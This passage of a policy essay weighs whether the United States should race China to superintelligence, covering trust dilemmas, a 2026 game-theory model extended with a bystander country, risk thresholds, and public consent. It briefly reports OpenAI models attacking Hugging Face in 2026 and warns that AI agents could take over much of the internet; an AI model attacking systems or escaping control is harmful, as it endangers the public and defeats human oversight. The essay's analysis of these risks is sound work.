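Katzke and Futerman answer that the two countries face what they call a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off if neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. They think superintelligence fits the second case because even the winner of a race would run a serious risk of war, tyranny or losing control. A government that saw this would not want to race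 alone, and would want to know what the other side was doing.

A state may be able to detect a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, and they think intelligence agencies could spot both. Inspectors could check how companies use their computers, and chips could carry built-in controls. These checks need not be perfect, because a government that is afraid of winning the race has less reason to cheat.

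Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon and Brundage, are less hopeful. They argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, which would make a ban very hard to enforce. These difficulties are serious for a permanent ban, but less so for an agreement to slow down for several years while the largest systems still need data centres visible from space.

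The United States could also share what it learns about alignment without waiting for a treaty, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. It did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. These alternatives make it hard to argue that racing is the only way for the United States to stay safe.

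### Would a faster race be a steadier one?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, offers a different reason for speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when each government is unsure what the other has and how it plans to use it. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore thinks a short period of uncertainty would be safer than a long one. Once AGI arrives, it might help keep the peace by forecasting how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade, so that leaders misread each other less often.

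Brundage takes the opposite view, that speed is itself the danger because it makes companies careless. Around 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model's safety. He grants that companies had also become better at testing. But if this fully explained the shorter tests, they would be fixing more of the known faults before release, and he did not see this happening.

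Kreps gives less support to racing than her title, "Racing Toward Clarity", suggests. She wants progress to be transparent as well as fast, with enough published about tests and computing power for governments to see where their rivals stand. She would treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon for the winner. A real race would push both sides towards secrecy, and she admits that a country that opened up alone might lose by it. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. On that timetable it is reasonable to worry about a long period of uncertainty, but AI is already helping to build its successors, so there may not be one. The AI failures she considers are mostly wrong answers that mislead a government in a crisis, which is a much smaller problem than a system nobody can stop.

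### What would a lead buy?

Much of the case for racing depends on the promise to use the lead to work on safety. Nobody could check how that might go until the autumn of 2026, when one of the leading companies tried it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk.

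Amodei still argues for staying ahead. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He says his company should show by example that careful work is possible, and denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

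The November essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the same passage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China.

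The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will make far less difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the next model will start later but from a better position. By this measure, Anthropic has used up only about 1% of the American lead.

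In the same model, another of Anthropic's promises has a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new AI model to help develop the next one. If it did this throughout the period of fastest progress, AI would take over AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI's takeover of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, so they are more useful for comparing the two waiting periods than as exact predictions.

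It would be unfair to judge the six weeks only by how much they delay dangerous AI. If Anthropic uses them to make its model much harder to steal, the world could be safer even if the delay is tiny. The company also gave something up by waiting, which most promises about safety don't require.

But it is a poor sign for Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States may be up to a year ahead of China, but its leading companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic can give up only its own lead over OpenAI and Google. The country could use its lead over China only if all of them slowed down together, and Amodei says that some ways of arranging this would be legally difficult without government help. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

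The American lead may also be too short to reduce the risk enough. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. If so, the United States could use up its entire lead and still not be close. Amodei estimates a year or two, but even that is longer than the American lead of 6 to 12 months. Either way, most or all of the remaining time would have to come from an agreement with China, which the race was supposed to make unnecessary.

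Lifland would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would have it resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This is roughly what the necessity test requires. China could use the pause to catch up, as the Joint Chiefs feared the Soviet Union would in 1954, but a pause of a few months would risk only part of the lead. It would also show what China does when the United States stops, which is the one piece of evidence missing.

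### Washington in late 2026

The American government wants to win the race, but it has begun to say more about safety. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, but when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives much the same account from the Chinese side and reports that the next round is planned for November.

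A few days later Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, Trump also used the occasion to support building more data centres.

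None of these steps slows AI development. An incident channel could help contain an accident, and audits might catch a dangerous system before its owner uses it. But the dialogue weakens the claim that China will not talk about the dangers. If the United States now says that it has no choice but to race, it will have to explain what happened when it asked China to cooperate instead.

### Who speaks for the free world?

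Aschenbrenner's chapter title "The free world must prevail" suggests that the United States would be acting for many countries besides itself. Some of its allies might agree, as they do about nuclear weapons. But the free world has no common legislature, and people in other democracies, such as Brazil and Kenya, did not elect the American government.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. This is closer to a fair exchange than anything the nuclear powers offered. But if C turned down the offer, it would give up the benefits and still be in danger from a misaligned AI. It would also face a coalition with overwhelming military power.

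Bystander governments have said little about superintelligence specifically, but their statements on AI do not sound like permission to race. In November 2023, Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and Nigeria were among 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States and China. It warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and called for countries to deal with such risks together. In February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement in Paris in favour of safe and inclusive AI, but the United States refused. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 is between their two governments only, so if either reports an AI out of control, the other countries in danger will find out only if someone tells them.

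## A 2026 model of the race, with a bystander country added

Supporters of racing often argue that a state that stops only hands victory to its rival, so no self-interested state will stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested this argument with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They found that two rivals could each have selfish reasons to pause if losing control of a superintelligence would be bad enough for them. (Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause, but they published their formulas, so anyone can check the result.)

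The model includes only the interests of the two rivals. Country C does not appear in it, although a catastrophe would harm its people just as much.

### How the model works

Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses puts safety first, but it has not given up and may still build the first superintelligence. For each state there are three possible results: it wins safely, its rival wins safely, or everyone suffers a catastrophe. Its best choice depends on four quantities:

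- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win scores 1 and a safe loss scores 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is how far below zero a catastrophe scores. Roussel and colleagues call it C, but here it is K, to avoid confusion with Country C.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas one of the states always wins, so in practice σ measures how much luck decides the race.

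A fifth number stays the same throughout. If the winner paused, its system is safe, but if it raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state's expected score is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)K] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)K],

where s is its own safety level (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races) and r is its rival's.

Suppose A and B are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and luck plays a fairly small part (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and scores 0.5. If A races while B pauses, A's chance of winning rises to 82%, and A scores 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15K). That is 0.57 when K is 1 and 0.45 when K is 2, so A does better by racing only if K is below about 1.6.

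If B is already racing, A has much less reason to pause, because pausing cuts its chance of winning to 18% and leaves most of the danger in place. A would then prefer to pause only if K is above about 8.9, which means the drop from defeat to catastrophe must be nearly nine times as large as the drop from victory to defeat.

### Four kinds of race

Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds", which depend on K and on the size of the lead. Putting the same settings into their formulas gives the values of K in the table. The frontrunner in the last column would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

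| World | What the states do | Two level states | A clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | K below 1.6 | K below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | K from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not arise |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Does not arise | K from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | K above 8.9 | K above 3.6 |

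In Preemption, both states would be better off if both paused, but each fears losing more than it fears catastrophe. In Trust, each state will hold back if it expects the other to, which is the dilemma Katzke and Futerman had already described. In Subversion, the frontrunner is so likely to win that it has no need to gamble, but the laggard has reason to because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

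A clear lead makes a shared pause easier to reach, since K has to exceed only 3.6 instead of 8.9. That gives some support to Aschenbrenner's wish for a healthy lead. But the lead helps only because the frontrunner pauses, and if K is between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard takes advantage of the pause.

Pausing also becomes easier if losing is less terrible or luck matters more. For two evenly matched states, Safe Harmony starts at 5.9 instead of 8.9 when W is lowered to 0.7, and at 2.2 when σ is raised to 0.2.

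Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They point to the scientists' warnings of 2023, the Bletchley Declaration, and an agreement in May 2024 by ten countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes. Since then the evidence has been more mixed. Rendall and colleagues report that in early 2025 the Trump administration targeted all federal employees on probation for dismissal, including most of those working on AI. Fear of the rival may also have grown, and this matters because K measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the prize for winning.

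### Where the 15% comes from

The 15% comes from surveys of experts, including the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its question about extinction had three versions. Depending on the version, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and the mean was between 14.4% and 19.4%. Roussel and colleagues also cite an older survey in which experts put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

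So 15% is a reasonable summary of the researchers' average opinion, but they were estimating the danger from AI as a whole, not the danger that racing adds. The model also assumes that pausing removes the danger completely, which favors the case for a pause.

Average opinion may be a poor guide here anyway. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. It also cites P(doom) estimates ranging from effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

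The 15% risk also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, because the formulas assume that giving up more safety always makes a state faster. If racing carried a 30% risk, two evenly matched states would reach Safe Harmony only once K passed 21. In the model, a more dangerous race would therefore be harder to leave. That could be true of some shortcuts, but others can add risk while saving hardly any time.

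Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Real races unfold over years, and the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. They expect that more competitors would leave less room for a pause.

### Adding Country C

The calculation that follows is only an illustration. It is not part of Roussel and colleagues' work, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that if A holds back, the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and if there is no catastrophe, A and B are equally likely to win. If A races, the risk rises to 15%, but A's chance of winning without a catastrophe rises to 80%. A values its own win at 1 and B's win at 0. Its expected scores are:

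- A holds back: 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05K = 0.475 − 0.05K
- A races: 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15K = 0.68 − 0.15K

Racing adds 0.205 to A's payoff and subtracts 0.10K, so A benefits from racing if K is below 2.05. A government would still race, though only just, if it thought the gap between defeat and catastrophe was twice the gap between victory and defeat.

Country C would rather A won, but not by much. It values A's win at 1 and B's at 0.8, perhaps because it trades with both and expects neither to treat it as an equal. Its scores are:

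- A holds back: 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) − 0.05K = 0.855 − 0.05K
- A races: 0.85 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8) − 0.15K = 0.816 − 0.15K

C is worse off if A races, even if K is 0, because a better chance that its preferred side wins is worth less to C than the extra 10% chance of having no future under either winner. If K is 1, A gains 0.105 by racing and C loses 0.139.

Proportionality counts harm to outsiders. If the racers are the United States and China, nearly four-fifths of humanity live in bystander countries. If most of those countries are like C, the total harm from A's racing is much greater than A's gain, even if A gives its own citizens some extra weight.

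### When a bystander should want A to race

C's answer changes if B will build the same AI just as carelessly, so that the risk is 15% whatever A does. C then scores 0.816 if A races and 0.765 if A holds back, before subtracting the same loss for catastrophe from each. A's racing now makes C better off because it makes the better winner more likely without adding to the risk.

C's answer also changes if it fears B more. A small democracy next door to B might value B's victory at 0, as A does, and would then have the same threshold as A, 2.05. The table shows the cases in between, with the risk again rising from 5% to 15%.

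| Value the bystander puts on B's win | It gains from A's racing if |
|---|---|
| 0 | K is below 2.05 |
| 0.25 | K is below 1.29 |
| 0.5 | K is below 0.53 |
| 0.8 | Never |

Bystanders can therefore disagree with one another as well as with A, so one bystander's support for A's race does not mean the others support it.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, how A's decision to race affects the same C depends partly on whether B is racing. The two states are again level, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, and C still values B's win at 0.8. If B is pausing, A's decision to race raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to about 12%, and C always loses. If B is racing, A's decision raises the risk only from about 12% to 15%, and C gains as long as K is below about 1. A would race against a racing B as long as K is below 8.9. So if B is racing and K is between about 1 and 8.9, A would race in its own interest,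 but C would want it to pause.

The case for racing on C's behalf therefore depends mainly on how much risk A's hurry adds and how much worse C would fare under B than under A. The added risk depends partly on whether B is racing, and there is little evidence so far that China is racing to superintelligence. It also depends on how careful A is, since a careful A that beat a careless B could lower the risk. C should judge how much worse it would fare under B, because A has an obvious interest in thinking that everyone fears B as much as it does.

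### The Faust parameter

People who agree on the size of the risk could still disagree about how much is acceptable. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working with OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

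That is nearly seven thousand times the threshold Pearl Buck attributed to Compton, who was worried about the Nazis. But Aaronson was describing his own tolerance for risk and did not propose it as a rule for governments. A state that adopted his figure would apply it to people who might be less curious than he is, and so less willing to take the risk.

Häggström points out that a limit of 2% is a poor guide to releasing any single AI model. If 2% is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every rival's releases too. After 35 separate risks of 2%, the chance of at least one disaster is

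1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 0.51.

To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06%.

This assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If the 2% reflected doubt about whether systems of a certain kind were deadly at all, surviving the first release would be good evidence that the next was safe, and the total might stay close to 2%. But each new system is usually more capable than the last, so one safe release is only weak evidence that the next will be safe. If A and B each allow themselves a 2% risk, C faces nearly 4%. A limit should therefore apply to the whole series of releases, which no single company or state controls.

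Häggström gives no figure for his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a much more permissive answer by counting the cost of waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. Suppose people alive now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could raise that to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

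(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom was comparing an immediate launch with never launching, but a state deciding whether to race is choosing between sooner and later. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means about 62 million more deaths if superintelligence would have prevented all of them. An extra 10% chance of killing 8 billion people adds 800 million expected deaths. On those figures, A would have to bring superintelligence forward by about 13 years to make up for the added risk. Bostrom also calculates whether waiting would be better, and when he finds that it would, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

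In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also recommends that readers not fixate on the specific numbers, and he says that other important factors are missing. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, and that most people would refuse such a trade if asked. Bostrom does not mention consent, but Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

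*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who wants the best for society as a whole, and reaches far more cautious conclusions. In one case, the planner accepts a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction only if the chance of AI causing extinction 50 years later is below 1.2%. Society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Both papers weigh benefits against risks, so a government could probably find a respectable calculation to support the answer it wanted.

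### Expected value when everything is at stake

A very high value of K makes A's decision depend almost entirely on whether racing adds to the risk or reduces it. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could put K in the millions. Suppose A persuaded itself that its engineers were slightly more careful than B's, so that racing would cut the risk from 15% to 14.9%. That difference is far too small for anyone to measure, but a large enough K would require A to race because of it, whatever C preferred.

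Tiny probabilities cause a similar problem. Häggström observes that crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Nobody stays at home for that reason, which is partly why he won't let expected deaths alone settle the matter. The example is a good reason to ignore far-fetched dangers, but a risk of 2% or 15% is not far-fetched, and people buy insurance against much smaller risks.

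A more serious difficulty is that the probabilities may not mean much. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no past event resembles human extinction by AI closely enough to help estimate its probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a more worried group put it at 25%. He thinks a single number hides whether the uncertainty comes from randomness or ignorance.

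Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but you have firm evidence for only one star in six, and as many as four sides could have one. Similarly, an expert who puts the chance of disaster at 25% may have strong evidence that disaster is a third as likely as safety, or almost no evidence either way. Lohn would have officials also ask how strong the evidence is for disaster and how strong it is against.

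Ignorance does not make the danger safe to disregard. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Häggström concludes that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. A could reply that B's victory would also be a disaster it can't safely ignore. But A can respond to that danger without racing, by guarding its laboratories and negotiating with B, whereas C can do very little to protect itself from A's superintelligence once A has switched it on.

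## The 2025 call to make superintelligence wait for public agreement

Country C can do very little once State A has switched on a superintelligence, so any say its people have must come beforehand. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a short Statement on Superintelligence that would give the public a say. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

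The first condition is about whether building superintelligence would be reasonable, and the second is about whether anyone would be entitled to build it. Scientists might agree that a system was safe while most people still refused to live with it.

In March 2023 the same institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause on training AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That pause would have ended on schedule regardless of what researchers had learned. One of the 2025 signatories, writing in Asia Times, stresses that the new statement is not a call for another temporary pause. The ban would have no end date, so it would stay in place if the public never agreed to lift it. By contrast, a company may develop most technologies unless somebody stops it.

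### Who signed, and who objected

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* lists Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and several AI researchers based in China. More than 800 people had signed when the statement came out, and tens of thousands had by the end of the year.

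Mullen and Rice are perhaps the most interesting signatories, because their jobs had been to worry about America's rivals. But the group was self-selected, and none of its members can speak for Country C.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). It pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a road map to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Wu's plan is better evidence of Chinese ambition than most, though it is a company's plan and not the government's. The objection works well against an American ban that China ignores, but less well against one that covers both countries, which is what the signatories want. Their statement, however, includes no way to get China to agree or to check that it complies.

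It is also unclear how scientists could agree that superintelligence is safe if nobody may build it. Before the Trinity test, physicists could calculate that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation for superintelligence. They might learn a great deal from studying weaker systems, which the statement would still allow, but somebody would have to decide when a system was too capable to build. The statement doesn't specify who would decide this, which countries' publics must agree, or how strong their agreement must be.

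### What Americans and Britons told pollsters

Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute surveyed about 2,000 adults a few weeks before it published the statement. Only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", according to a reader's summary in the comments on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64% result.

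In a 2023 YouGov poll, only 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. So some of those who want proof of safety may be worried about lost jobs or fake videos rather than extinction.

British opinion looks similar. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of these, 60% favoured a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans, and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them.

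Campaigners paid for both the 64% poll and the British one, and the wording probably helped them. Hardly anyone will say that a dangerous machine should be released before it is safe, and the word "unregulated" attracts little support. Some of the 64% would surely change their minds if asked whether they would still want to wait if China might not, or if waiting delayed cures for their own illnesses.

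Even a perfect poll of Americans would reveal little about what bystanders think. American adults are about 3% of humanity, and they are the public of State A, one of the two countries most likely to win. The British are more like bystanders, but their government is a close American ally. A poll in Kenya or Indonesia would be better evidence of what C thinks.

### Eight billion vetoes

"Buy-in" is a looser word than "consent", and the signatories may have picked it for that reason. The strictest sense of consent comes from medicine, where a surgeon explains the risks of an operation and the patient may refuse it for any reason or none. This works because one patient's refusal doesn't stop anyone else from having the operation.

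The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson considered applying the same rule to a large engineering project. If everyone affected has a veto, the project stops, because someone will always refuse. If it goes ahead over their objections, Hansson thinks the procedure should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". In the case of superintelligence, even one objector in a million would mean about 8,000 people. Häggström, who sets out this dilemma, adds that a veto for everyone would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people rich.

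The veto is also unfair because someone who blocks superintelligence chooses for other people too, including a patient whose disease it might have cured. If A may not gamble with a stranger's life, it is not clear why a single stranger should be able to refuse the cure on everyone's behalf. The two cases aren't equal, since blocking superintelligence would leave the patient no worse off than he is now. But the comparison suggests that a person's right to control what happens to her cannot settle a question when every answer affects everyone.

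One way out is to ask what reasonable people would agree to. Most of us would accept a tiny risk from a neighbour's car in return for being able to drive, so the neighbour need not ask each of us for permission. This kind of consent is hypothetical, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if I would have sold you my bicycle for a fair price, you may not take it and leave the money.

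Hypothetical consent is more useful for ruling out a gamble than for permitting one. If A cannot describe any reasonable person in C who would accept the gamble, A should stop. If it can, it has good reason to ask C, whose people may know something that A does not. A is also a poor judge of how C would answer, because it has an interest in the answer being yes.

Governments could consent by treaty. A would then have to persuade fewer than 200 governments instead of 8 billion people, and governments can attach conditions, as the Marshall Islanders did in their 1954 petition. But if the treaty needed every government's signature, each would have a veto, which a rival of A might use for reasons unrelated to safety. A poor country might also sign because it depends on A's loans. And although a dictator is probably the only person who can sign for his people, he would be signing without having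 asked them.

The last possibility is a vote. If every person's vote counted equally, people outside the United States and China would have nearly four-fifths of the votes. In the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, Tuvalu's 10,000 people count for as much as India's 1.4 billion. Neither system gives a vote to children, who are more than a quarter of humanity and stand to lose the most years of life.

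A vote doesn't remove Hansson's difficulty, because the losing side still hasn't agreed. Losers usually have reason to accept a result because they can try to reverse it next time, but they couldn't reverse a vote to launch a superintelligence that kills everyone. That is a good argument for requiring much more than 51%, and perhaps for holding more than one vote.

Häggström prefers democratic elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaigns and voters understand it, but he wrote in August 2025 that the world had nothing of the kind. A citizens' assembly would be easier to organize. Before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, organizers chose 100 people by lottery from around the world, gave them expert evidence and had them discuss what governments should do. An assembly like that could not authorize anything, but unlike a telephone poll, it could show what people in Kenya and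 Indonesia think once they have had time to learn about the question.

### Consent to dimming the sun

Häggström thinks geoengineering, meaning deliberate attempts to change the climate, is the nearest parallel to superintelligence in the writing on consent, and he refers to a 2016 paper by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong. In the best-known proposal, aircraft would spray tiny particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions do the same, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree.

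A single rich country could probably afford to do this alone. It might act for good reasons and save lives in countries it never consulted. But it might also shift the rains that farmers there depend on, and nobody could opt out because everyone shares the same atmosphere.

Wong separates explicit consent, which people state, from hypothetical consent and from implied consent, which we infer from what people do. Someone who orders a meal in a restaurant has agreed to pay for it without saying so. Implied consent requires a real alternative. In David Hume's eighteenth-century example, a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not agree to obey the captain merely by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. People cannot leave the planet to avoid geoengineering or a superintelligence. A billion people's use of chatbots does not show that they accept the risk of later AI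 systems.

The Oxford Principles, which a group of British academics proposed in 2009, try to turn these ideas into rules for geoengineering. They ask geoengineers to notify and consult the people affected and, ideally, to obtain their prior informed consent. They also ask for open publication of results, independent assessment of the effects, and rules in place before anyone deploys the technology. Consent is only an ideal because the group knew that nobody could get it from everyone on Earth.

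A small case from Sweden shows how this can work. In 2021, Harvard researchers wanted to fly a balloon near Kiruna to test equipment for a later experiment with reflective particles. The flight would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected that the researchers had not consulted it and that the technology was too dangerous to pursue. The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had talked to the public, and in 2024 Harvard dropped the experiment.

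The Saami objected to where the balloon research was leading, though the balloon itself put them in no physical danger. Their objection caused little disruption at that stage, even if one could say that a few people blocked research that might have helped billions. If they had waited until a government was spraying particles every day, stopping would have been dangerous, because the warming that the particles had been hiding would have returned within a few years. The people of C have a similar reason to speak before A's programme is so far along that A can't risk listening to them.

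Geoengineering is the easier case in most ways. A country could release a small amount of particles, measure the result and stop, and the particles would fall out of the air in a year or two. The country would also be responding to a danger that threatens everyone, whereas A is responding to B. If governments have not managed to agree on who may dim the sun, they will probably find it harder to agree on who may build a superintelligence.

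### Living at someone else's discretion

Maheshwari and Nyholm, whose account of risk rests on domination, offer a reason why consent should matter even if nothing goes wrong, and it fits States A and C well. They draw on a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as not being under another person's unchecked power. The standard example is a slave with a kind master, who never beats him and lets him do as he likes. On this view the slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it.

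Imposing a risk at will uses the same kind of power. If A's president can launch a system that might kill everyone whenever she chooses, the lives of the people of C depend on her discretion. Even if she is wise and careful and the launch goes perfectly, they still depend on her mood and her advisers, and they have no way to make her consider their interests.

This account helps with Hansson's dilemma, because the lack of a check is what makes power dominating, and a veto is only one kind of check. My neighbour does not need my permission to drive past my house, but he needs a licence, he must obey a speed limit I had a vote on, and I can take him to court. C could have something similar if A had to justify its plans to a body that could stop them and in which C had a voice. C might lose the argument, but it would still be in a different position from the slave. But a veto for C would put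 everyone who wanted superintelligence at C's discretion.

The domination objection faces two difficulties. First, A can reply that it is racing to prevent B from dominating C far more thoroughly. This reply has some force if B really is about to win, but A would be exercising unchecked power over C now to spare it B's power later, without asking C which it preferred. Second, domination doesn't depend on how large the risk is. A well-supervised project with a 15% chance of killing everyone dominates nobody, but it is still a terrible idea. An account of what makes risk wrong therefore needs proportionality as well.

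### Nobody voted on electricity

Critics of a public vote can point out that the world never held one on the car, electricity or the internet. All three changed the lives of people who had no say, and killed some of them. If inventors had waited for strong public buy-in, many modern comforts might have arrived decades late.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a vote on every new technology. But those technologies spread town by town, so people could watch what happened to the first users. Countries could refuse or regulate them, and later generations could correct mistakes. None of this would be possible with a superintelligence that escaped control. Nuclear tests are a better comparison, and the public did demand a say in them, although it got one late. Governments have also sometimes voted before acting on the whole world. At the World Health Assembly, the members of the World Health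 Organization voted for the campaign to eradicate smallpox before it began.

The more serious reply is that an authoritarian rival would not seek anyone's agreement. If A spends three years consulting the world while B spends them building superintelligence, C may end up worse off despite having been consulted. Under some of the values for a bystander country in the 2026 model of the race, C would want A to go first.

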